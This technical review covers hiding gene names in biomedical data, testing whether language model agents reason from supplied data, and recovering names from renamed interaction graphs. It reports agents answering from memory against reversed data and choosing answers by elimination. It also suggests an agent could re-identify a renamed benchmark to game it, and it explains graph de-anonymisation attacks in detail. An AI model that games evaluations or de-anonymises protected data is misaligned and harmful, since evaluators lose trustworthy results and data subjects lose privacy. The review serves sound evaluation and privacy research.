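Names are harder to replace in free text than in a table because no column shows where they are. Software has to recognise which words are names and then link each one to a database entry, and it makes mistakes at both stages.

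Linking fails when a name has several meanings. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* (Sänger, Garda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TPO, which can stand for thyroid peroxidase or thrombopoietin, the products of two different human genes. Genes in different species can also share a symbol, and the sentence often doesn't mention the species, which *BELXTR* (2026) notes is a problem for systems that link one sentence at a time. One tool that Sänger and colleagues tested linked every mention of BRCA1 to the capuchin monkey's version of the gene. A script that relied on this tool would give all the mentions the same pseudonym, but not the one given to human BRCA1 in an accompanying table.

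Gene symbols are hard to recognize in text because many have other uses. CLOCK, REST and IMPACT, for example, are human genes as well as ordinary English words. The 2005 thesaurus project searched 13 years of abstracts for abbreviations and found 10,398 that matched a gene symbol, and 5,639 of these had at least one meaning that appeared unrelated to the gene.

Texts often refer to organisms by everyday words. In a set of figure captions that Sänger and colleagues used, "patient" and "patients" referred to humans 282 times, and "human" did 228 times. "Larvae" was among the most common words for the fruit fly. Replacing only the species names would leave these words in place.

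### How many names survive

Recall is the share of real mentions that a tool finds. If a text contains N mentions and the recall is r, then N × (1 − r) of them remain.

Chen, Su and Sun (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, compared three models on NLM-Gene, a set of abstracts with marked gene names from several species. They had not trained their own model, BioSelectTune, on these abstracts. Patel and colleagues tested tools on 288 full articles with 20,486 marked microbe names. *STRUCTSENSE* (2025) tested general language models on a standard set of texts with marked species names. *Cancer-Alterome* (2024) gives a figure for PubTator, a widely used tool for marking up biomedical articles.

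| Names | Tool | Source | Recall (%) | Missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | PubTator | *Cancer-Alterome* | 81 | 190,000 |
| Genes | BioSelectTune-8B | Chen and colleagues | 80.64 | 193,600 |
| Genes | BioMedBERT | Chen and colleagues | 79.50 | 205,000 |
| Genes | BioNER-LLaMA2 | Chen and colleagues | 77.00 | 230,000 |
| Microbes | BioBERT, trained on microbe names | Patel and colleagues | 91.11 | 88,900 |
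| Microbes | gpt-oss-20b | Patel and colleagues | 82.74 | 172,600 |
| Microbes | BERN2, for species in general | Patel and colleagues | 23.17 | 768,300 |
| Species | Qwen | *STRUCTSENSE* | 90.6 | 94,000 |
| Species | GPT-4o-mini | *STRUCTSENSE* | 81.0 | 190,000 |

These gene recognisers would leave around 200,000 names per million. Newer tools may do better. A 2026 review, *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, reports an F1 score of 0.894 for GNorm2, PubTator's newer component. F1 is an average of recall and precision (the share of a tool's finds that are correct), so the same score can come from different recalls. The lowest possible recall, reached if precision is perfect, is 0.894 / (2 − 0.894) = 0.81, so GNorm2 would miss at most about 190,000 names per million.

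The figures are not strictly comparable because the studies count partial matches differently. In Chen and colleagues' figures and the microbe figures above, a name counts as found only if the tool marks exactly the right words. This can be too strict, for example when a tool marks "AKT-1 gene" instead of "AKT-1". Counting partial matches raises the best recall for microbes to 92.58%, but a partial match can leave part of a name in the text, such as "crispatus" when only the first word of *Lactobacillus crispatus* is replaced.

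If the script needs to know a name's type, the model must label the name correctly as well as find it. Qwen found 90.6% of the species names but labelled only 56.1% as species, and it labelled many of the others as genes, proteins or biological processes. A script that replaced only the names labelled as species would miss about 44% of the species names.

Names that occur often are harder to remove completely. If each mention had an independent 80.64% chance of replacement, all ten mentions of a gene would be replaced only about 12% of the time (0.8064¹⁰). In practice, tools tend to miss the same unusual names repeatedly, so they remove some names completely and leave others almost everywhere. The resulting training data would contain many genes under both their names and their pseudonyms.

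Sänger and colleagues also found that tools generally did much worse on new collections of text than their published scores suggested, and that they struggled most with rarely mentioned entities. Missing rare names matters less in a test of a model's memory, since famous names carry the most information, but it is a serious problem for a training set that is supposed to contain no names.

A second pass can catch some missed names by searching the text for every string in the mapping. This works well for distinctive names, but for symbols such as REST it will also replace ordinary words. Patel and colleagues' trained model found some misspelled names that an exact search would miss, so it makes sense to use both methods. Neither reliably catches descriptions such as "the rod opsin gene". If no names may remain, it is safer to leave out free text and keep only tables that a person can check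 column by column.

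## Testing a language model with the names hidden

A name-hiding test runs a model on the same task with real names and with pseudonyms, and compares the scores. The two scores alone are hard to interpret. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly with gene names and 60% with pseudonyms, it may have relied on information about the genes from its training data, the pseudonyms themselves may have made the task harder, or some of the gap may be chance. If the score stays at 90%, the model may have analysed the data both times, or it may have identified the study from the background text. Running more versions of the task helps to distinguish these explanations.

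### The versions of a task

The core design has four versions: real names or pseudonyms, each with or without the data. Without the data, the model sees only the question, the answer options and any background text. Repeated runs of the same version show how much the answers vary by chance.

Zhang and Li also edited the data itself. Their question about PECAM1 is which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) identifies endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon. They prepared the following versions of the question's data file.

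| Version | Change to the data | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 |
| Reordered | Genes and cells shuffled, cell and donor labels replaced | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None |
| Reversed | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped in every cell | PAX7 |

They ran this question 16 times under real names, using six agents. On the original data, the agents chose PECAM1 in all 16 runs. After the swap, they switched to PAX7 in five runs and kept PECAM1 in eleven. With PECAM1 deleted, they still chose it in all 16 runs, although in three they also reported that the data did not support an answer.

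Zhang and Li give a short proof that even a careful reading of a model's work on the original data cannot show whether the model would change its answer if the data were reversed. For any run, two agents could produce the same complete record even though only one of them would change its answer on the reversed data. A grader who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score, so telling them apart requires changing the data.

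### Ten gene tasks with and without names

The questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark of 193 multiple-choice questions based on the conclusions of published single-cell studies. Zhang and Li found 22 that they could answer by computing a single statistic from the supplied data. They dropped four of these because the data did not support the official answer. Of the remaining 18 questions, ten contained gene names that could be replaced.

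The experiment tested three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra). Each model ran three times on every version of the data. The agents had no web access and received the same prompt in every version. The renamed part of the experiment had original, withdrawn, reversed and no-data versions, with 600 runs in total.

The four core scores for the Claude models combined were:

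| | With data | Without data |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 94% | 87% |
| Pseudonyms | 91% | 27% |

Each comparison between two cells isolates something different:

- **Without data, names against pseudonyms (87% − 27% = 60 points).** This is how much the names help a model that has nothing to analyse. The 27% is close to what guessing among four options would give.
- **With names, data against no data (94% − 87% = 7 points).** This is what the data add when the model can also use its memory.
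- **With pseudonyms, data against no data (91% − 27% = 64 points).** This is what the data add when memory is of little use.
- **With data, names against pseudonyms (94% − 91% = 3 points).** This is the total cost of renaming, including both lost knowledge and any confusion that the pseudonyms cause.

A benchmark with an ordinary no-data check would report the 7-point gain, which suggests that the agents make little use of the data, but the 64-point gain shows that they can analyse it well. When the names are real, memory and data mostly lead to the same answers, so the score can't show which one a model used.

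Reversing the evidence makes the data contradict the agent's memory. The Claude agents followed the reversed data in 58% of runs with real names and 93% with pseudonyms. The results for each model are below, with the real-name score first and the pseudonym score second. The last column counts a correct answer only if the agent also followed the new data when the evidence was reversed, and changed its answer or reported that the data could not support one when the evidence was withdrawn.

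| Model | Correct with data (%) | Correct without data (%) | Followed reversed data (%) | Passed all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 97 → 100 | 90 → 40 | 60 → 100 | 37 → 60 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100 → 90 | 97 → 37 | 43 → 97 | 23 → 67 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87 → 83 | 73 → 3 | 70 → 83 | 57 → 80 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 → 93 | 87 → 30 | 53 → 93 | 20 → 57 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 90 → 83 | 87 → 27 | 53 → 87 | 23 → 53 |

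Haiku followed reversed data more often than any other model with real names, but least often with pseudonyms. A test using only real names would therefore have made Haiku look best at following data, even though the other models were better at it when they couldn't rely on a remembered answer. Haiku still has the highest score in the last column, mainly because it changed its answer more often when the evidence was missing.

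Each percentage for a single model comes from 30 runs on ten questions, so one unusual question can move it by 10 points. Zhang and Li estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the ten questions. For the Claude models combined, the changes in no-data accuracy, following reversed data and the combined measure were clearly different from zero, but the 3-point fall in accuracy with data was not.

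### Whether a model should follow reversed data

Rejecting reversed data can be reasonable. In one task, Zhang and Li moved RHO expression from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells. Sonnet 5 identified cones as having the highest RHO, but wrote that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" based on known biology. A human analyst might also suspect a labelling error in the same table.

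This can explain only some of the results. Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, 67% of the time, only slightly more often than the 61% across all 18 tasks.

Renaming largely removes the difficulty. A model has no good reason to reject a measurement showing that G21386 is active in cone cells, so its response to the reversed data shows whether it can carry out the analysis. The rise from 58% to 93% suggests that the agents usually could, and that their prior knowledge interfered when they saw the real names.

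One result fits less well with the explanation that memory overrides data. If it does, agents should follow reversals less often on questions they can answer from memory. Across all 18 tasks under real names, they followed the reversal in 62% of runs where their answer without data had been correct and in 57% of the other runs. But this comparison mixes different questions, and some reversals may be easier to detect than others. The renaming experiment is a better test because it compares each question with itself. Zhang and Li still describe competition from prior knowledge as an important explanation but not the only possible one, because renaming also removes other cues that a name gives.

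### Recognised studies and answers by elimination

One of the ten tasks remained easy without data after renaming, with the models answering correctly 80% of the time. It concerned age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. The models identified the study from the background text and recalled its finding that genes linked to the disease are active in Müller glia, the supporting cells of the retina.

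The conclusion is the same without this task. When given no data on the other nine tasks, both groups of models scored 85% with real names. With pseudonyms, the Claude models scored 22% and the GPT models 20%. Switching from real names to pseudonyms also raised the share of runs that followed reversed data, from 54% to 93% for Claude and from 48% to 89% for GPT.

The version with pseudonyms and no data helps find such leaks. If a model does much better than chance on a question in that version, something in the wording has revealed the answer. The background text is a likely source, and rerunning the version without it would show how much it contributes. With real names, removing the background lowered the Claude agents' no-data accuracy only from 83% to 78% across the 18 tasks, because the questions contained most of what the models needed.

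Answers by elimination are harder to prevent. When Zhang and Li deleted the correct gene from the dataset, the agents could still measure the other three options, find that none fitted, and choose the missing one. Renaming does not stop this. One agent explained that "G21386 is not in the dataset, so C was chosen by elimination." With the data withdrawn, the Claude agents still received 52% of the available credit when genes had pseudonyms, compared with 79% when they had real names.

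Adding the answer option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" helps. Zhang and Li tested this with real names on all 18 tasks. When the evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents chose the new option in 57% of runs, and the credit for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%. The agents never chose the option on the original data. This option would be worth combining with pseudonyms, because each addresses a weakness that the other leaves.

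The benchmark's answer key is wrong for reversed data, so scoring against it penalises a model for following the data. Language models acting as judges made the same mistake when given the original key. In a random pair of runs, one that followed the reversal and one that did not, the judge based on Opus 5.5 preferred the first only about 12% of the time. This rose to 83% when the instructions said that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer.

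### Ranking drug targets with and without names

Many real uses of language models in biology have no answer key. Cuccarese developed epistemic blinding for a system that ranks genes as possible drug targets, where nobody knows the correct ranking. The protocol has six steps:

1. Decide which columns contain names that the model may know.
2. Give each name a code, and use the same code in every dataset.
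3. Look for other features that could identify an entity, and rescale, group or remove them.
4. Shuffle the rows and write the table into a prompt.
5. Give the model the coded and named prompts in separate new sessions, and compare the answers.
6. Convert the codes in the answer back to names.

Cuccarese applied it to four cancers. For each, a scoring formula picked 100 candidate genes without using their names, and a Claude model then ranked the best 20 based on seven numerical features, such as how often the gene is mutated.

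| Cancer | Overlap of the two top-20 lists | Approved drug targets found, in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 90% | 6 of 6 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 80% | 1 of 1 |
| Colorectal cancer (chromosomally unstable) | 90% | 1 of 1 |
| Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 75% | 3 of 3 |

The average overlap was 84%, so renaming changed about three of the 20 genes. Some well-known genes ranked much higher when the model was given their names. KRAS rose from fifth to first in colorectal cancer, and PTEN rose from fifteenth to third in glioblastoma. Less well-known genes ranked lower. DPP8, which had the strongest scores on several features in the glioblastoma data, fell from third to ninth.

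Cuccarese interprets these shifts as a bias towards famous genes. But there was only one run per condition for each cancer, so we don't know how much two rankings differ when nothing has changed. If two runs with real names also shared about 17 of their 20 genes, the 84% overlap would be no evidence that the names had any effect. Individual shifts are even less certain, because the largest of 100 shifts can be large by chance.

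The paper does include repeated runs on another problem, picking 20 undervalued companies from the S&P 500 share index. Across five random seeds, the named and coded lists shared 12 to 14 companies. The gap between the two conditions was therefore fairly stable, but each seed compared a named list with a coded one, and a baseline would need two lists produced under the same condition.

The unchanged recovery of approved targets is also weaker evidence than it appears. Every list contained all the approved targets, so neither condition could have scored higher. With only 11 targets in total, and one each for two of the cancers, the test could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

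The model's explanations are more convincing evidence. When it could see the name KRAS, it cited "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", a fact about existing drugs that was not in the data. This shows that the model brought in outside knowledge, but not how much that knowledge affected the ranking.

The paper gives two different mutation frequencies for the coded version of KRAS, 42.1% in a quoted explanation and 38% in a table summarising the explanations. According to the same table, the model also mentioned a mutation hotspot at codon 12 and mutations in a GTPase domain when the gene's name was hidden. Neither is among the seven features that Cuccarese lists, and together they describe KRAS quite closely. The model may have had more information than the paper describes, or it may have recognised the gene from its mutation frequency, in which case the coded condition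 was not fully blind.

### Predicting disease from renamed genes and DNA

*GenoMorph* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model can reason through biological pathways when the gene names are hidden. A pathway is a series of interactions between molecules, such as the steps by which a damaged gene leads to a disease. The test items come from KEGG, a public database of pathways. Each item contains a question and the DNA around a genetic variant, up to 1,024 letters on either side. The model has to name the disease.

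The renamed version gives each gene and molecule a single pseudonym, used throughout the training and test data, and leaves the DNA unchanged. The main results are below. BioReason is an earlier system that, like GenoMorph, connects the DNA model Evo2 to the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. GenoMorph+ is GenoMorph after another round of training on its own successful answers.

| Model | Input | Accuracy with names (%) | Accuracy with pseudonyms (%) | Loss (points) |
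|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 61.4 | 12.8 | 48.6 |
| Gemini | Text | 70.3 | 8.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3 | Text | 89.0 | 49.3 | 39.7 |
| BioReason (supervised training) | Text and DNA | 90.7 | 60.3 | 30.4 |
| GenoMorph | Text and DNA | 95.5 | 92.1 | 3.4 |
| GenoMorph+ | Text and DNA | 97.6 | 94.8 | 2.8 |

The large losses for GPT-4o and Gemini are weak evidence about their ability to reason. These models did not receive the DNA and had no training on the benchmark, so the pseudonyms left them with almost nothing to reason from. They took only the two versions without data, out of the four in the design.

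The small losses for GenoMorph are the main evidence for pathway reasoning. The paper defines the goal as

f(S, Q) = f(S, A(Q)),

where f is the model, S is the DNA sequence, Q is the question, and A replaces every name in it with a pseudonym. In words, the model should give the same answer whether or not it sees the names. But a model could satisfy this equation perfectly by ignoring the names and memorising which DNA goes with which disease.

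A stretch of 2,048 DNA letters is nearly always enough to identify its place in the human genome. If two variants lie close together in the same gene, the stretches around them overlap. A model trained on one variant paired with its disease can then recognise the other in the test, even with the gene's name hidden, without learning anything about the pathway.

The pseudonyms themselves provide another shortcut. If BRCA1 becomes gene_1 everywhere and several training items link gene_1 to breast cancer, the model can learn that link, just as it would with the real name, and use it in the test. Global renaming keeps the model from using what it already knew about the gene, but the model can still learn about the pseudonym during training.

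The Qwen3 result suggests that something like this happened. *GenoMorph* lists Qwen3 as untrained on the task in one table and as a trained model in another. It was almost certainly trained, since an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters would be very unlikely to beat GPT-4o by 28 points with names and 37 points with pseudonyms. If so, it scored 49.3% with pseudonyms without any DNA, using only the pseudonyms, the wording of the questions and how common each disease was. Disease frequency may account for much of that score, because Qwen3's F1 score is only 0.19 out of 1 when every disease counts equally.

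Access to the shortcuts was not enough to produce a high score. A simpler version of GenoMorph had the same DNA and pseudonyms but scored only 55.9% on the renamed test. Its score rose to 90.3% after the researchers added LatentSp, a training method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with internal computation when the model is confident about them. But better training can help a model learn either shortcuts or pathways, so the improvement does not show which GenoMorph learned.

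Changes to the test could separate these possibilities:

- Giving each gene a new pseudonym in the test set would break any links between pseudonyms and diseases that the model learned in training.
- Keeping every variant of a gene in either the training set or the test set would stop the model from matching overlapping DNA.
- Swapping the DNA between test items would show whether the answers depend on it.

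If GenoMorph still scored above 90% with new pseudonyms and unfamiliar genes, the case for pathway reasoning would be much stronger.

The error analysis also has a small problem. The paper analyses 13 errors and describes them as all of the final model's mistakes, but the reported accuracies all fit a test set of 290 items, which would mean seven errors for GenoMorph+ with names and 15 with pseudonyms. The settings for the initial training list only one random seed, so it is hard to tell how much the scores would vary if the researchers retrained the model.

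### When renaming itself lowers the score

A model can do worse with pseudonyms even if it was not relying on memory. In the game-rules experiment by Świechowski and colleagues, the form of the replacement names alone changed the scores.

Privacy researchers have also tested models with names hidden. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024 on eleven general benchmarks. They used software to replace names and other identifying details with numbered labels such as LOC-1, and restored the original details in each answer before scoring it.

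Some replacements made the questions impossible to answer properly. One question asked when a solar eclipse occurs, and the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with two location labels, leaving nothing to indicate which of the two the Moon should block. In a question about exchange rates, the software replaced both prices, which removed the information needed to work out whether the euro had risen or fallen. Wrong answers to questions like these are evidence that the test was badly constructed rather than that the model relied on memorisation.

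The largest losses were on RGB, a benchmark that asks models to answer from supplied documents. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. This drop matters for name-hiding tests because RGB's documents are meant to provide the evidence, as a gene table does. The items contained about 79 mentions of names and other replaced details on average, so the labels may have made the documents very hard to follow. But the number of replacements cannot be the whole explanation. MUSR, a benchmark of reasoning over long stories, had 67 mentions per item, and the same model scored 0.70 with and without the labels. One difference is that MUSR items had about nine distinct entities each, while RGB items had about 35.

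Renaming can also raise a score for the wrong reasons. In one medical question, the software replaced three of the four answer options with product labels. The model chose the only option left unchanged and received full marks, although the paper lists a different option as the reference answer. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the names in these questions may trigger false associations.

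They also found that the more capable models' scores fell more on average. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 percentage points and Teuken-7B lost 2.3. They take this as a sign that stronger models depend more on specific names. A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that Teuken-7B's scores had less room to fall, since they were almost zero on two of the benchmarks even with the original text.

Two of their findings are useful for designing a test. Giving each entity its own pseudonym worked much better than replacing every entity with the same redaction marker. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with distinct pseudonyms and 0.52 with the single marker. Telling the model that the text had been anonymised made no clear difference, so a test probably does not need this warning.

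Zhang and Li's results suggest that the pseudonyms caused little disruption in their tasks, because accuracy with data fell by only 3 points. That drop could understate the disruption if the pseudonyms confused the agents on some questions but kept them from relying on misleading memories on others. But the agents also followed reversed data 93% of the time, which would be difficult if they could not work with the identifiers.

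*GenoMorph* has no similar check for its text-only models. A researcher could measure disruption directly by renaming entities that are absent from a model's training data. The test would use a table of invented gene names and questions that the table answers, and compare scores before and after replacing the names with pseudonyms. Any consistent fall in the score would have to come from the form of the identifiers. Real genes with almost no literature, such as many whose symbols begin with LOC, would serve much the same purpose. If renaming lowers the score by 5 points for obscure genes and 30 points for famous ones, then about 25 of the 30 points are probably due to what the model learned about the famous genes in training.

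### When the names add little

Hiding the names may make no difference because the names never helped the model, so that result does not show that the model was reasoning from the data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, studied a task where names probably don't help. They asked language models whether a gene's activity would change after a drug treatment or after researchers suppressed another gene. The models received the real names, and the prompts encouraged them to use their knowledge of biology.

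The models often gave plausible explanations for wrong predictions. In one dataset of melanoma cells, Mistral-7B predicted a change in 92.1% of the cases it answered, when the true rate was 29.0%. One can usually think of some biological connection between a drug and a gene, and the models tended to predict a measurable effect on the basis of such a connection.

The scoring method made a large difference. Yuan and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a change than to one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They calculated it across all cases and also separately for each gene, which tests whether the model can tell which treatments affect that gene. With a standard prompt, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.666 overall on the melanoma data but only 0.492 per gene. On a leukaemia dataset, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.511 overall and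 0.485 per gene.

Yuan and colleagues did not hide any names, but their results show where hiding them would be uninformative. A model that already scores at chance with real names has no useful knowledge for renaming to remove, so its score would probably stay the same. The versions without data help identify these cases. If a model with no data to analyse does no better with real names than with pseudonyms, the names are not helping it on that task.

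A language model could also score well overall without working out the effect of a particular treatment, because some genes respond to many treatments and others to very few. STATE, a specialised model for predicting the effects of treatments on cells, scored 0.992 overall on the melanoma data but 0.492 per gene. It could predict which genes tend to respond, but not which treatments affect them. A language model with a table of past responses could do the same under pseudonyms by counting how often each gene had changed before.

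To improve the predictions, Yuan and colleagues showed the models what had happened to the same gene under related treatments, including cases where it had not changed. The per-gene score rose to 0.556 for GPT-5.4 mini on the melanoma data and 0.607 for Qwen3.5-9B on the leukaemia data. These scores are modest, but a name-hiding test could still be useful because the prompt now contains measurements that a model could reason from. The researchers found the related treatments by looking up their names in a database of biological relationships, so this lookup would have to come before the renaming.

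## Recovering names from an interaction graph

An attacker can recover the names in a globally renamed interaction graph by lining it up with a named one. Mathematicians call this task graph matching, and biologists call it network alignment.

Suppose both graphs contain n proteins. Let A_ij be 1 if the named graph has an edge between proteins i and j, and 0 if it doesn't, and let B record the edges of the renamed graph in the same way. A matching π pairs each name i with a pseudonym π(i). The usual aim is to preserve as many edges as possible, which means choosing π to maximise

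Σ A_ij × B_π(i)π(j), summed over all pairs i < j.

Each term is 1 if two proteins interact in the named graph and their proposed pseudonyms interact in the renamed one. Trying every matching is infeasible because 20,000 proteins have 20,000! possible matchings, and writing down a single one takes about 257,000 bits. Practical methods need clues that narrow the choice.

### Signatures and symmetry

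One clue to a node's identity is its signature, a description that doesn't depend on its name. The simplest signature is the node's degree, or number of partners. A richer one also lists the degrees of those partners. GRAAL, an early alignment program, counts the small subgraphs of each shape, such as triangles and short paths, that a node touches. According to *Applied Graph-Mining Algorithms to Study Biomolecular Interaction Networks*, GRAAL then pairs nodes from the two graphs whose counts are similar, and a variant called H-GRAAL finds the set of pairs with the lowest total difference.

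Colour refinement builds each node's signature in rounds. It starts by giving every node the same colour. In each round, two nodes of the same colour get different colours if they have different numbers of neighbours of some colour. It stops when a round splits no group of same-coloured nodes.

In a graph of six proteins with the edges A-B, A-C, A-D, B-C, D-E and D-F, the first round separates nodes by degree, and the second by the degrees of their neighbours.

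| Node | Degree | Neighbours' degrees | Group after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2, 2, 3 | A alone |
| B | 2 | 2, 3 | B and C |
| C | 2 | 2, 3 | B and C |
| D | 3 | 1, 1, 3 | D alone |
| E | 1 | 3 | E and F |
| F | 1 | 3 | E and F |

A and D start out alike, with three partners each, but the second round separates them. B and C are never separated, and neither are E and F. Swapping B with C leaves the list of edges unchanged, so the graph gives no way to tell which is which. Such a relabelling is called an automorphism. Cullina and Kiyavash (2017) point out in *Exact alignment recovery for correlated Erdős-Rényi graphs* that combining an automorphism with the true matching gives another matching with no errors.

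An attacker with a perfect named copy of this graph can therefore be sure of A and D but must guess within each of the two pairs. Each guess gets both names right or both wrong, so on average it gets one right. The expected total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 names out of six, and the chance of getting all six is one in four. Randomly assigning names within a group of k interchangeable nodes gets one right on average, whatever k is, so the expected number of correct names equals the number of groups, counting A and D as groups of one.

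More computing power or a better model can't overcome this limit. Each group is an anonymity set, whose members an attacker can't tell apart using the available evidence. Large sets are likely wherever many proteins have the same single partner, as E and F do. In 2018, the rat network in BioGRID, a public database of interactions, averaged three partners per protein, but *SANA* (Wang, Atkinson and Hayes, 2022) lists one protein with 808. Many of those 808 probably had no other recorded partner. However, symmetry protects only the names of a set's members. An attacker who can't tell B from C still learns the place in the graph that they share.

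Colour refinement can also stop before it reaches this limit. In a graph made of one ring of six nodes and two separate triangles, every node has two neighbours, so the method keeps all the nodes in one group, even though the ring and the triangles have different structures. Protein graphs are too irregular for this to matter much.

Missing edges matter more. Suppose the attacker's named graph lacks the edge B-C. A and D now each have two partners of degree 1 and one of degree 3, so they become interchangeable, as do B, C, E and F. Eight matchings preserve all five remaining edges, and choosing one at random gets only two names right on average. Methods for real data therefore look for similar signatures and don't require equal ones. *MAGNA* (Saraph and Milenković, 2013) describes IsoRank as scoring two nodes as a good match if their neighbours are good matches. This is roughly a softer form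 of colour refinement.

### Spreading from anchors

An anchor is an entity whose name the attacker already knows, and having one makes the problem much easier. If the attacker knows which pseudonym is B, the other pseudonym in that pair must be C, and the expected score in the six-node graph rises from four to five.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, turned this into a method for large networks of people. It works in two stages. In the first, the attacker finds a few anchors, for example by searching for four people who all know one another and who have the right numbers of contacts and shared contacts. The second stage spreads outwards:

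1. Pick a node u in one graph that has no match yet.
2. Score each unmatched node v in the other graph by counting the neighbours of u that already have a match among the neighbours of v.
3. Divide the score by the square root of v's degree, since nodes with many neighbours would otherwise win too often.
4. Accept the best candidate only if it stands out. The test is the gap between the two highest scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores.
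5. Repeat the comparison in the opposite direction, and keep the match only if it leads back to u.
6. Continue through both graphs, revisiting earlier matches as new ones add evidence, until nothing changes.

The outcome depends sharply on the number of anchors. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested pairs of graphs with over 100,000 nodes each. The graphs in each pair shared a quarter of their nodes and half of the edges between those nodes. With too few anchors, the process stopped after identifying a few dozen nodes at most. Once there were enough anchors for it to spread through much of the network, adding more made little difference. Almost all of the change occurred between 15 and 45 anchors, though they caution that these numbers depend heavily on the graph and on how the attacker picks the anchors.

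Their main test used two real networks that had grown separately. Flickr, a photo-sharing site, was the named reference, and Twitter had its names removed. Starting from 150 anchors, the method identified 30.8% of the known overlapping users correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and made no match for the other 57%. These percentages give more weight to users with more contacts. Of the wrong matches, 41% named a direct neighbour of the right person. In a protein graph, such a mistake could still reveal a good deal about a protein's function, because neighbours often work together.

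In *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) explain how they used the same approach to win a contest for predicting missing links in an anonymised social network. The contest was meant to reward prediction, but they won largely by re-identifying the nodes and finding the answers in a named copy of the network. An agent with web access could do the same with a renamed protein benchmark.

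Anchors for proteins are easy to find, because any name, sequence or well-known drug that the renaming missed can provide one. Very large hubs may be identifiable from their degree alone. In BioGRID's 2018 network for baker's yeast, one protein had 3,603 partners out of 5,984 proteins, so anyone with a similar graph could recognize it. Some attacks start without anchors and use the spreading stage to find their own, and *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack (2016)* calls these "self-starting".

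### How many shared edges are enough

Mathematicians have worked out when the graphs alone contain enough information to recover the names. Their standard model starts from a parent graph in which each pair of n nodes has an edge with probability p. Each edge of the parent then appears in each of two copies with probability s, independently. The names are removed from one copy, and the attacker has both copies.

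On average, a node has np neighbours in the parent graph, nps in each copy, and nps² that appear in both. The last number, the mean shared degree, matters most.

In this model, Cullina and Kiyavash show that the most probable matching is the one that preserves the most edges. Each extra shared edge multiplies the odds in favour of a matching by

(1 − 2ps + ps²) / (p(1 − s)²).

For p = 0.002 and s = 0.5, this factor is about 2,000. It is large because edges are rare, so a wrong matching seldom aligns two edges by chance.

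Recovering every name needs

nps² > ln n,

approximately. Cullina and Kiyavash proved that above this threshold the best matching is almost certainly correct throughout, and that below it any method will almost certainly make a mistake. The proof of success assumes fairly sparse graphs whose edges overlap enough. Wu, Xu and Yu (2021), in *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching*, found the exact threshold for denser graphs as well.

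The logarithm comes from the least connected nodes. If a protein has no shared edges, nothing confirms its match, and two such proteins can usually swap names without making the overall match worse. In a large sparse graph with mean shared degree c, a node has no shared edges with probability close to e^(−c), so about n × e^(−c) nodes have none. That number falls to one when c = ln n.

For 20,000 genes, ln n is 9.9. With s = 0.5, a mean shared degree of 9.9 corresponds to a mean observed degree of 9.9 / 0.5, or about 20 partners per protein in each copy. The exact formula gives a value closer to 21. These figures are only a guide for any particular graph, because the theorems describe the limit of large n. The table shows how quickly the unmatched remainder shrinks.

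| Mean observed degree (s = 0.5) | Mean shared degree | Proteins with no shared edge, out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7,358 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,707 |
| 8 | 4 | 366 |
| 12 | 6 | 50 |
| 16 | 8 | 7 |
| 19.8 | 9.9 | 1 |

Recovering most of a dataset's names takes a much lower mean shared degree than recovering all of them. Cullina, Kiyavash and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Recovery of Erdős-Rényi Graph Alignment via k-Core Alignment*, proved that the recoverable fraction approaches 100% as the mean shared degree grows, however slowly. Their method looks for a matching in which every matched node has at least k shared edges, and leaves the other nodes unmatched. Wu and colleagues showed that in sparse graphs some fixed fraction is recoverable above an even lower threshold. For 20,000 genes and s = 0.5, their condition is a mean shared degree of about 4, or eight observed partners per gene,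 although the guaranteed fraction may be small. They also proved that no fixed fraction can be recovered when the mean shared degree is below 1, provided the parent graph is dense enough.

### Possible in principle, slow in practice

These thresholds assume unlimited computing time. In 2022, fast methods with proven success needed either sparse graphs or two copies that were almost identical. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Random graph matching at Otter's threshold via counting chandeliers*, gave the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of n) and works for both sparse and dense graphs at a stated level of correlation. It needs

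ρ² > 0.338,

where ρ is the correlation between the two copies' edges. In sparse graphs ρ is close to s, so each copy must keep at least about 58% of the parent's edges. With s = 0.5, ρ² is only about 0.25. Two such copies with 25 partners per protein contain enough information to recover every name, but this algorithm comes with no guarantee of finding them.

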